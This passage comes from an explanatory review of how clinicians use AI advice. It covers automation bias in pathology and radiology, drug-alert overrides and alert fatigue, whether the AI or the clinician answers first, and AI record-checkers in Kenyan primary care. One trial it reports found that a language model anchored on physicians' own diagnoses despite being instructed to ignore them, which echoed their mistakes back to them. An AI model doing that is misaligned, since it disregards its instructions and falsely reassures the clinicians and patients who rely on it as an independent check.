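Martin asked which radiologists gained most from AI. Those who were less accurate without it gained more, since they had more errors to correct. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with better *calibration* gained more. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches her accuracy, so a radiologist who is right 90% of the time but 99% confident on average is poorly calibrated. One standard deviation of better calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, which is large compared with the average gain of 0.52.

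This makes sense if good calibration helps a radiologist recognise when she needs advice. But Martin's results are associations, so they do not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help. The associations were also weaker in some subsets of the data.

The same reader can show both underweighting and automation bias. If she cannot tell which of the AI's answers are right, she may shift her judgement partway towards all of them, which is too little when the AI is right and too much when it is wrong.

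### Both failures in pathology

Rosbach and colleagues measured this kind of partial movement in an experiment on estimating the percentage of tumour cells. In the experts' final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would therefore end up at roughly 30%.

That shift can matter to the patient. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because 25% is the minimum share of tumour cells that one DNA sequencing method requires. If the true figure was 20%, the expert in this example has moved from a correct answer to an incorrect one without accepting the AI's answer.

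The 7% rate of automation bias reported earlier comes from this measure. In 38 of 560 consultations, an expert crossed from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side after inaccurate advice. In 29 others, an expert crossed the other way after accurate advice. Harmful crossings therefore slightly outnumbered helpful ones, although the estimates' average distance from the truth fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. A hospital that used the estimates to decide which samples to sequence would care more about the crossings than the average distance.

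The 7% is a share of all 560 consultations, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate must be higher among consultations where a wrong AI answer could have misled the expert. However, the experts never repeated the task without AI, and some would have crossed the threshold the second time simply because these estimates vary.

To create time pressure, the researchers gave experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. In cases of automation bias, errors averaged 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it, but the difference could easily be chance because there were only 19 such cases in each condition. There is better evidence that pressure made experts rely more on the AI in general. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). A countdown is also a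 poor imitation of a long worklist, where a pathologist can decide which cases deserve more time.

In a second experiment, the AI gave a diagnosis instead of a number. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI. Beside each slide, the software displayed one of four diagnoses, ranging from normal tissue to invasive cancer, with a confidence score and an optional heat map.

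AI helped the pathologists find cancer. They missed it in 35 of 312 readings of cancer slides with AI, compared with about 54 without, judging by their average detection rate. The 35 misses included both kinds of failure:

- In 19, the AI was wrong as well. Five of these were cancers that pathologists had recognised when working without AI.
- In 15 others, the AI correctly identified cancer, but the pathologist diagnosed high-grade dysplasia, an abnormality that can precede cancer.

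Pathologists thus missed almost as many cancers when they did not accept a correct verdict as when the AI's verdict was wrong. The five reversals are more troubling in one respect, because the patients would have been better off if the pathologist had never seen the AI's answer. All the AI's misleading verdicts had low confidence scores, which the less experienced pathologists did not heed.

The pathologists were much better at correcting the AI when it overdiagnosed. It mistook high-grade dysplasia for cancer on three slides, and they corrected all three. A pathologist who is shown a diagnosis of invasive cancer will probably look for the invasion, but she has less reason to search when the diagnosis is reassuring.

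### When a verdict saves time

Reassuring verdicts also seem to be the ones that save radiologists time. Shin and colleagues timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital in late 2021 as they read 18,680 chest radiographs in their normal work. The AI's results were visible for two months and hidden for two.

| | AI results hidden | AI results visible |
|---|---|---|
| All radiographs | 14.8 s | 13.3 s |
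| AI detected nothing | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
| AI detected an abnormality | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |

The researchers give much the same explanation as in Singapore, that an AI result with no findings makes radiologists more confident that a radiograph is normal. When the AI marked an abnormality, radiologists had to judge whether it was real and describe it, which took as long as working without AI. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether saving 2.3 seconds when the AI detected nothing led them to miss any diagnoses.

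The study's figures may also understate how long alerts can take. The researchers excluded readings of more than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total, and some of those may have taken so long because the radiologist doubted a mark. The pattern was different in a study by Kim and colleagues at health screening centres, which Shin and colleagues cite. The median reading time there rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI, and normal radiographs took longer while abnormal ones took less time.

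The uncertainty remains with more recent software. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read radiographs from 1,200 patients five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial products. Three radiologists were faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. Four became more confident, but none of the products consistently improved the radiologists' accuracy.

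Some radiologists were less accurate on pleural effusions and lung nodules with certain products than without them, because they reported more false positives. The false effusion in the invented case is this kind of error. The researchers judged accuracy mainly against the original clinical reports, with CT results where available, so a few of the false positives may have been faint effusions that the original radiologist missed. Even so, a department could not have predicted from the product alone whether a given radiologist would become faster or less accurate.

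The time AI saves also depends on what radiologists have to report. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists looked for liver lesions on CT scans of patients with suspected spread of bowel cancer. When they had to report every lesion, AI reduced their median reading time from 38 to 30 seconds. When they had to report only lesions that might be cancer, it fell from 18 to 17 seconds. The software presumably saved them from having to find and list harmless lesions, but they still had to decide themselves which ones looked malignant.

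## Offering alerts and diagnostic advice to accept or override

Radiologists in the embolism study rejected 16% of the software's positive calls. Doctors override most of the warnings they see about drugs they are prescribing. Most of these medication alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI, but they also give clinicians a finished answer to accept or override.

### From order to override

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record, including allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If a rule matches, an interruptive alert opens over the order, and she has to respond before she can continue. She can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list. Accepting the alert takes more work than overriding it, because she has to find another drug or dose instead of clicking once or twice.

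O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of alerts about drug interactions. Prescribers overrode 79.8% of the alerts, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed. A smaller meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an override rate of 90%. Override rates have been high for years. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies published up to 2019, covering all kinds of medication alerts, and found rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

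Prescribers who override a warning may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). Taken literally, these reasons mean that the physicians kept the drug and followed the advice, but they may have picked whichever reason let them dismiss the alert fastest.

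Logs can undercount overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later ordered the same drug again, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

### How many overrides were justified

To judge whether an override was appropriate, reviewers (usually pharmacists or physicians) compare the prescriber's reason with the patient's chart and with guidelines. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Some of that spread must come from the alerts and the prescribers, but the reviewers' criteria probably also matter. Poly and colleagues found excellent agreement between reviewers within a study. They also found that the share of drug interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies.

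Two of the older studies, both covering 2009 to 2011, differ widely on how often overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68.2% of overrides appropriate (338 of 496). The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, who might be expected to do worse than average. The figure was 12% in a study by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues review.

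Nanji's results also show that an override rate alone is not very informative. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts overridden inappropriately (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
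| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were justified and few of the kidney overrides were. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would treat the two as the same problem, and might well turn off the kidney alerts as a nuisance.

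Even an inappropriate override harms the patient only some of the time, and researchers seldom follow patients to see whether it did. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

### How alert fatigue arises

*Alert fatigue* is the usual explanation for high override rates. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, describe it as a state in which excessive or irrelevant alerts lead clinicians to engage with alerts too little to provide appropriate care.

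Irrelevant alerts are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 of every 1,000 orders are dangerous and the software flags nine of those and 10% of the safe orders. Prescribers then see 108 alerts, of which nine, or 8%, are for dangerous orders. If the hospital lowers the threshold so that the software flags all ten dangerous orders and 20% of the safe ones, prescribers see 208 alerts, and only 5% are for dangerous orders. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* describes the same trade-off, in which greater sensitivity produces more false alarms and clinicians become desensitised. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can then become a habit, and clinicians miss the alerts that are true.

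Faulty design also causes unnecessary alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital admission alert that fired when an outpatient clinician merely opened the patient's record, a fault that no change of threshold would fix.

A high override rate can have causes other than fatigue, though. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, physicians could not override alerts by reflex because they first had to contact a pharmacist for a password. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, presumably in many cases because they had considered the risk and accepted it.

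Clinicians also respond to what they know about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of them. They overrode 60% when the patient had been prescribed such a painkiller before and 4% when the patient had not, as calculated from the study's counts. A patient who has already taken the drug without trouble gives the doctor a reason, good or bad, to doubt the warning.

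Ray and colleagues point out that alert fatigue should push override rates up for every type of alert. In Nanji's study the rates differed widely between types, which suggests that prescribers were distinguishing between alerts and sometimes misjudging which ones mattered. Making the severity of an interaction clearer might help them more than reducing the number of alerts. If fatigue is causing the overrides, fewer and more specific alerts are the better remedy.

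Hospitals have no agreed way to tell which cause they are dealing with. Ray and colleagues examined 22 reviews and found that only one defined a measure of alert fatigue, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has validated that measure, and hospitals would have to keep judging individual overrides to use it, which is slow.

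### Wrong readings on electrocardiograms

Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, have long printed a suggested diagnosis next to the tracing. Doctors tend to treat this advice differently from a drug alert. *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) tested the influence of this advice in a randomised crossover experiment. Internal medicine residents read some tracings with the machine's interpretation and some without, and the researchers compared their answers with those of cardiologists.

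When the machine was right, seeing its interpretation raised the share of findings that residents read correctly from 53.1% to 68.1%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. The effect was clearer in a separate count of how often residents agreed with the machine's wrong interpretation, which was 67.7% of the time when they saw it and 34.6% when they did not.

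The mammography experiment lacked the second of those figures. Unaided residents made the same mistake as the software about a third of the time. Roughly half of residents' agreement with the software's wrong readings therefore reflects difficult tracings or gaps in their knowledge, and researchers who measured the catch rate without an unaided group would attribute all of it to the software.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* followed such errors through to treatment in routine primary care in Sweden. The computer had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders in 988 patients and was wrong in 89. Doctors left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs they did not need. Doctors therefore caught about 60% of the errors, well above the third that Biro's physicians caught in drafted messages. The comparison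 is loose, because doctors can check a computer's diagnosis against the electrocardiogram, whereas the errors in Biro's drafts were often omissions. The Swedish figures also cover only false diagnoses, not cases the computer missed.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model's diagnostic advice comes with fluent reasoning, which may make it harder to dismiss than a line of print above a tracing. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of such advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan, first reported in 2025. Forty-four physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

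Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the entire loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

All of them had completed at least 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not prevent the loss but may have reduced it; the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Like the mammography experiment, the trial also had no group working without AI. Half of the cases contained errors, far more than a hospital should tolerate in a product.

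*AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of this kind, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues with a similar result. Systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, or never obtained them from the model. In a later trial by the same group, physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer.

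*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports how often physicians misjudged the output of a single reasoning model. They trusted incorrect output in 67 cases (27.4%) and distrusted correct output in 37 (52.9%). The second mistake has the higher rate despite being less frequent because the percentages are calculated from different totals. A hospital comparing products on such percentages also needs the counts.

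### Errors removed and errors added

*Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to separate the mistakes that AI advice prevents from the new ones it causes. Four radiologists used written MRI reports on 200 patients to sort the plaque in each patient's two neck arteries into six American Heart Association classes. They did this first without AI and later with advice from each of two language models.

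The two junior radiologists made 800 readings in each condition. Their accuracy was 61.75% without AI and 87.75% with DeepSeek-R1, the better of the two models. Thirty-three readings (4.1%) were correct without AI and wrong with it. The paper does not identify which model was used for those 33, but the number fits its other totals for DeepSeek-R1. The full count below assumes it was DeepSeek-R1.

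| Junior readings | Correct with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 461 | 33 |
| Wrong without AI | 241 | 65 |

AI advice removed about seven errors for each one it added. The added errors made up 4.1% of the juniors' 800 readings, but 6.7% of the 494 that were correct to begin with, which were the only ones the advice could make wrong.

The seven-to-one ratio depends on who receives the advice. These juniors had no specialist training in the task and were wrong more than a third of the time, so the model had many errors to correct. For a reader who starts at 95% accuracy, the model can correct few errors, and its wrong advice could change many correct answers. Even the senior radiologists in this study started at only 77% and reached 92.25% with the model's advice.

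Most of the new errors were confusions between neighbouring classes, where the report was ambiguous. In 12 of the 33, the junior moved a deposit up into type VI, the class with bleeding or a damaged surface and a higher risk of stroke, and in four the junior moved one out of it. Wrongly moving a deposit into type VI may lead to unnecessary investigation, while wrongly moving one out could leave a dangerous deposit without close follow-up.

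As in the pathology experiment on tumour cells, some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts at a borderline case. Wang and colleagues also took the correct class from experts who read the same text, so the study measures how well radiologists apply the classification to a report, not whether the report described the artery correctly.

### Why the same button produces opposite habits

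Prescribers reject most drug alerts, and physicians often accept wrong diagnostic advice. Both groups may be giving whichever answer has usually been right.

If only 10 of every 100 drug alerts are warranted, a prescriber who overrides them all without reading makes the right choice 90 times. If 90 of every 100 diagnostic suggestions are correct, a physician who accepts them all without thinking is also right 90 times. Each is wrong in the 10 cases where attention would have helped the patient.

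In the formula given earlier, the prescriber's catch rate is 100% because she rejects every unwarranted alert, but her rate of wrong overrides is also 100%. The physician's rates are both zero. The final error is 10% for each of them. A vendor could therefore report a 100% catch rate for a system whose users never read its output.

Clinicians have the least reason to check software that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If always accepting its outputs, or always overriding them, is correct 90% of the time, that leaves 10 errors per 100 outputs. Careful checking that is correct 95% of the time would prevent five of them. At a minute per check, that is 20 minutes for each error prevented. If the software were right only half the time, always accepting or always overriding would produce 50 errors per 100 outputs, and the same checking would prevent 45 of them.

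Whether to accept an alert depends partly on how the possible harms of accepting and overriding it compare. A doctor may sensibly accept an allergy warning that is probably false if another drug would work as well, because a severe reaction is much worse than a needless substitution. The effort involved also matters. Doctors accepted nearly all the painkiller alerts for patients with no earlier prescription, which makes sense on both counts because there was no established treatment to disrupt.

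Hospitals can remove drug alerts that are seldom warranted, so that the rest are worth reading. Removing poor suggestions from an accurate diagnostic system, however, makes it more accurate and so strengthens clinicians' habit of accepting its advice. Withholding uncertain advice also increases false negatives, according to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025).

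If a hospital shows diagnostic advice in the same kind of window as its drug alerts, doctors may also close the advice out of habit. None of these studies tested that, but a pilot could check by timing how long the window stays open before the first click.

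## Deciding whether the AI or the clinician goes first

An editable draft usually puts the AI first, because the clinician needs text to edit. The software can show a verdict as soon as the case opens, when the clinician asks for it, or after she has recorded her own answer. A hospital can also have the clinician write the report or plan first and the AI check it for errors instead.

If the radiologist in the invented case sees the label "pleural effusion" before she has examined the left lung, anchoring may keep her judgement close to it. If she has already recorded that there is no effusion, she can compare the label with her own finding, so second reading should raise the catch rate. She will also have searched the top of the right lung without knowing that the AI found nothing there. But people can anchor on their own answers too. A radiologist who has recorded a mistaken finding may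 keep it even when the AI is correct, so second reading should also produce more wrong overrides.

### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 radiographs of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output as soon as they opened an image. The other eight entered provisional answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers. The researchers treated a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

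| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | 189 s | 191 s |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

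The "clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. Radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI, which helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right. The AI alone was 94% accurate, more accurate than either group of radiologists.

On the clearer findings, the catch rate was 0.62 with the AI shown at once and 0.66 with it shown afterwards, and the rates of wrong overrides were 0.04 and 0.06. By the formula for remaining errors, having the radiologist answer first produces fewer errors only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.04)). The AI was wrong on 6% of all findings, and at that rate the final error would be 6.0% with the AI first and 7.7% with the radiologist first. The one-third threshold is very uncertain because the difference between the catch rates was no larger than the margin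 of error on one of them.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers that initially differed from the AI's. In 47 of them, the radiologists added a finding that the AI had flagged. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained, so these radiologists would have been more accurate if they had revised more often. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort. The radiologists also had some reason to doubt the AI's flags, since the panel's majority supported only 52% of them.

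The order made little difference when the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of these findings when they saw the AI's output at once and 65% when they saw it afterwards. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may have examined the urgent findings carefully in either case. If so, showing the AI's output second mainly protects against anchoring on less urgent findings, where that protection is least needed.

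Seeing the AI's output from the start also made radiologists more likely to want help when they disagreed with it. They said they would consult a colleague about 11% of the findings they reported that the AI had not flagged, compared with 6% among radiologists who gave their own answer first. Average accuracy does not account for any errors that such consultations would prevent.

The extra step did not measurably slow the radiologists down, but the study could have missed a sizeable difference because individual radiologists' average times ranged from little more than a minute per image to over six. Those who answered first still rated the AI lower for improving their speed, at 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2 in the other group. One participant said the tool would be more productive if it put its findings into a report for radiologists to edit.

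The radiologists had only one image per animal and no clinical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. The researchers also chose difficult radiographs. The order might matter more or less in ordinary work.

### Making people think before they accept

Second reading is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting a person's quick judgement so that she reasons more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the technique to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation, and gives checklists and diagnostic time-outs as examples.

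Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. The forcing designs showed the suggestion only after participants had answered, after a 30-second wait, or when they clicked to see it.

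| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected, but their overall performance barely changed, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from these averages gives an accuracy on those questions of 67% with forcing and 72% without it. The veterinary radiologists who answered first also caught more of the AI's errors but rejected more of its correct answers.

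The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The benefit may therefore come from having time to think rather than from committing to an answer, in which case a short delay might work as well as a compulsory first answer. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs that most reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, so a hospital that adopts one should expect complaints. The participants were not clinicians, and an experienced radiologist may form a view without a prompt.

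### Advice before or after the physician's diagnosis

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders for diagnostic advice from a language model. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the software. For both groups, the software could compare the physician's answers with the AI's and criticise each diagnosis.

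Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. This 3-point difference could be due to chance, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87%, so relying on it was usually a good strategy in these cases.

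Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The physicians were evidently more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. The written critique may have helped, as may having one case to reconsider instead of 33 separate findings.

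Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Without six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

The trial also found a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, and in 3% when the AI answered first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's answers, but it seems to have anchored on them anyway. An AI that repeats the physician's mistake falsely reassures her. Software can avoid this by sending the model only the facts of the case and comparing the two answers afterwards.

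The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial cannot show which order leads physicians to catch more errors. In their systematic review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on such collaboration preliminary and highly uncertain, and recommend trials in real workflows.

### When the clinician writes and the AI checks

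In a reversed draft, the clinician writes the text and the AI checks it. Her text stays as written unless she changes it. If the AI misses an error, the record is no worse than it would have been without AI, provided that expecting the check didn't make her less careful. The AI can add an error only if she acts on a false alert.

The errors that remain depend on five quantities. The clinician makes errors in a share *p* of cases, and the AI flags a share *s* of those errors. She corrects a share *a* of the errors it flags. The AI also raises false alerts on a share *f* of correct cases, and she follows a share *b* of those into a mistake. Then:

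**final error = p(1 − sa) + (1 − p)fb**

Even a good AI checker achieves little if clinicians ignore it or become careless, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a clinician makes errors in 10% of cases, the AI flags 60% of them, and she corrects 80% of those. If the AI also raises false alerts on 5% of correct cases and she follows a tenth of them, the final error rate is about 5.7%. If she corrects only 40% of the errors it flags, the final rate is about 8%. Even if she corrects 80%, the check has no benefit if she relies on it so heavily that her own error rate rises from 10% to about 18%.

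Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses a checker of this kind called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. When an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medications, GPT-4o reviews the record so far. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe three grades of response:

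- **Green:** no concerns. A tick appears.
- **Yellow:** moderate concerns. A bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the plan unchanged.

In early tests, the AI checked the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the checks earlier. It added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. An older version that gave advice only on request was used in about 60% of visits.

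In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who did not know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of them. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which works out to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

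These are large effects, but the raters judged written records. An officer who wrote a fuller note after an alert could look like a better diagnostician without treating the patient differently. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. Later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

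Officers also had to learn to act on the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. For officers without the tool, the software calculated the same rate but hid the alerts. During the first month, officers who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't. Managers then coached them and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, and the rate fell substantially. Such pressure is risky because it rewards officers for resolving alerts even when the AI's advice is wrong.

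### What happened in the later trial

In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a larger test of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and in 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, they found an estimate that favoured the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

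Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher with the tool, but the tool did not detectably improve patients' health. Treatment failure was rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement, and many primary care patients recover even after an imperfect decision.

The researchers also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Experts judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The problem was therefore more often the officer's response than the alert. The review did not cover errors the AI failed to flag, so it does not show what share of errors the AI catches.

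Michigan Public (2026) describes one case in which an officer credits AI Consult with helping her identify a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. The effect may differ where clinicians have more training and support, and a researcher quoted in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says the findings still need to be evaluated in higher-income settings.

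### Checking radiology reports

A checker can find only errors that conflict with information it has. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to look for three kinds of error in trainees' breast imaging reports. To detect missing or added findings and misused terms, GPT-4o compared the trainee's draft with the senior radiologist's final version. This comparison is useful for teaching, but it cannot catch errors before the report is signed because the final version doesn't exist yet.

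For the remaining kind of error, the model was given only the draft and assessed whether the BI-RADS category followed from the findings described. On 100 reports, it agreed with the majority of four senior radiologists in 90.4% of cases. A hospital could run this check before a report is signed. But the researchers excluded drafts that closely resembled the final version, so in routine work a larger share of the model's alerts might be false.

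A text checker of this kind could help the radiologist in the invented case if she deleted the effusion from the findings but left it in the summary. It could not detect the missing pneumothorax, because a report that wrongly describes a normal lung can still be internally consistent. An AI that compared her report with the radiograph could flag a missed finding, but only if it had detected that finding itself. The AI in this case would not mention the pneumothorax and would flag the absence of an effusion.

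### How to choose the order

A department can vary the order from case to case. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases on which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. This would spare clinicians advice they don't need, but it depends on them recognising when they are wrong, and poorly calibrated clinicians are bad at that. For the cases clinicians read, a hospital can choose the order in four steps.

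1. **Compare the AI's accuracy with the crossover.** Estimate the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides for both orders, then calculate the AI error rate at which they perform equally. If the AI's error rate is well below that, showing it first should produce fewer errors.
2. **Weight the errors by harm.** With the veterinary figures, the crossover was about 33%. If an uncaught AI error did ten times as much harm as a wrong override, it would fall to about 5% (0.02 / (0.02 + 10 × 0.04)), and an AI that was wrong 6% of the time would be slightly safer shown second. Wrong overrides can also be missed findings, as when a radiologist dismisses a real pneumothorax, so the weights should reflect what each order causes clinicians to miss.
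3. **Check that clinicians have time for a real first answer.** A radiologist with a long worklist may click "normal" to reveal the AI's output. If time is short, ask first only about the one or two findings that would be most dangerous to miss, or let the AI check the finished work and interrupt only for serious problems.
4. **Decide what happens when they disagree.** Second reading achieves little if clinicians keep 95% of their answers regardless of the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for a written reason, or a second radiologist's opinion, when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI about a critical finding.

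For the emergency radiograph, these steps suggest combining the two orders. Before the draft opens, the software could prompt the radiologist to record whether there is a pneumothorax and put her answer into the text. This would add a few seconds, and she would never see the false statement "No pneumothorax". She would still have to find the false effusion in the draft.

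## Deciding what to show beside the output

Asking the radiologist about a pneumothorax before the draft opens does not help her with the false effusion. A designer could outline the suspicious area, add a confidence score or an explanation, or hide answers that are likely to be wrong. The main experiments on these options used verdicts, so applying their results to drafts takes some guesswork.

### Hiding answers that are likely to be wrong

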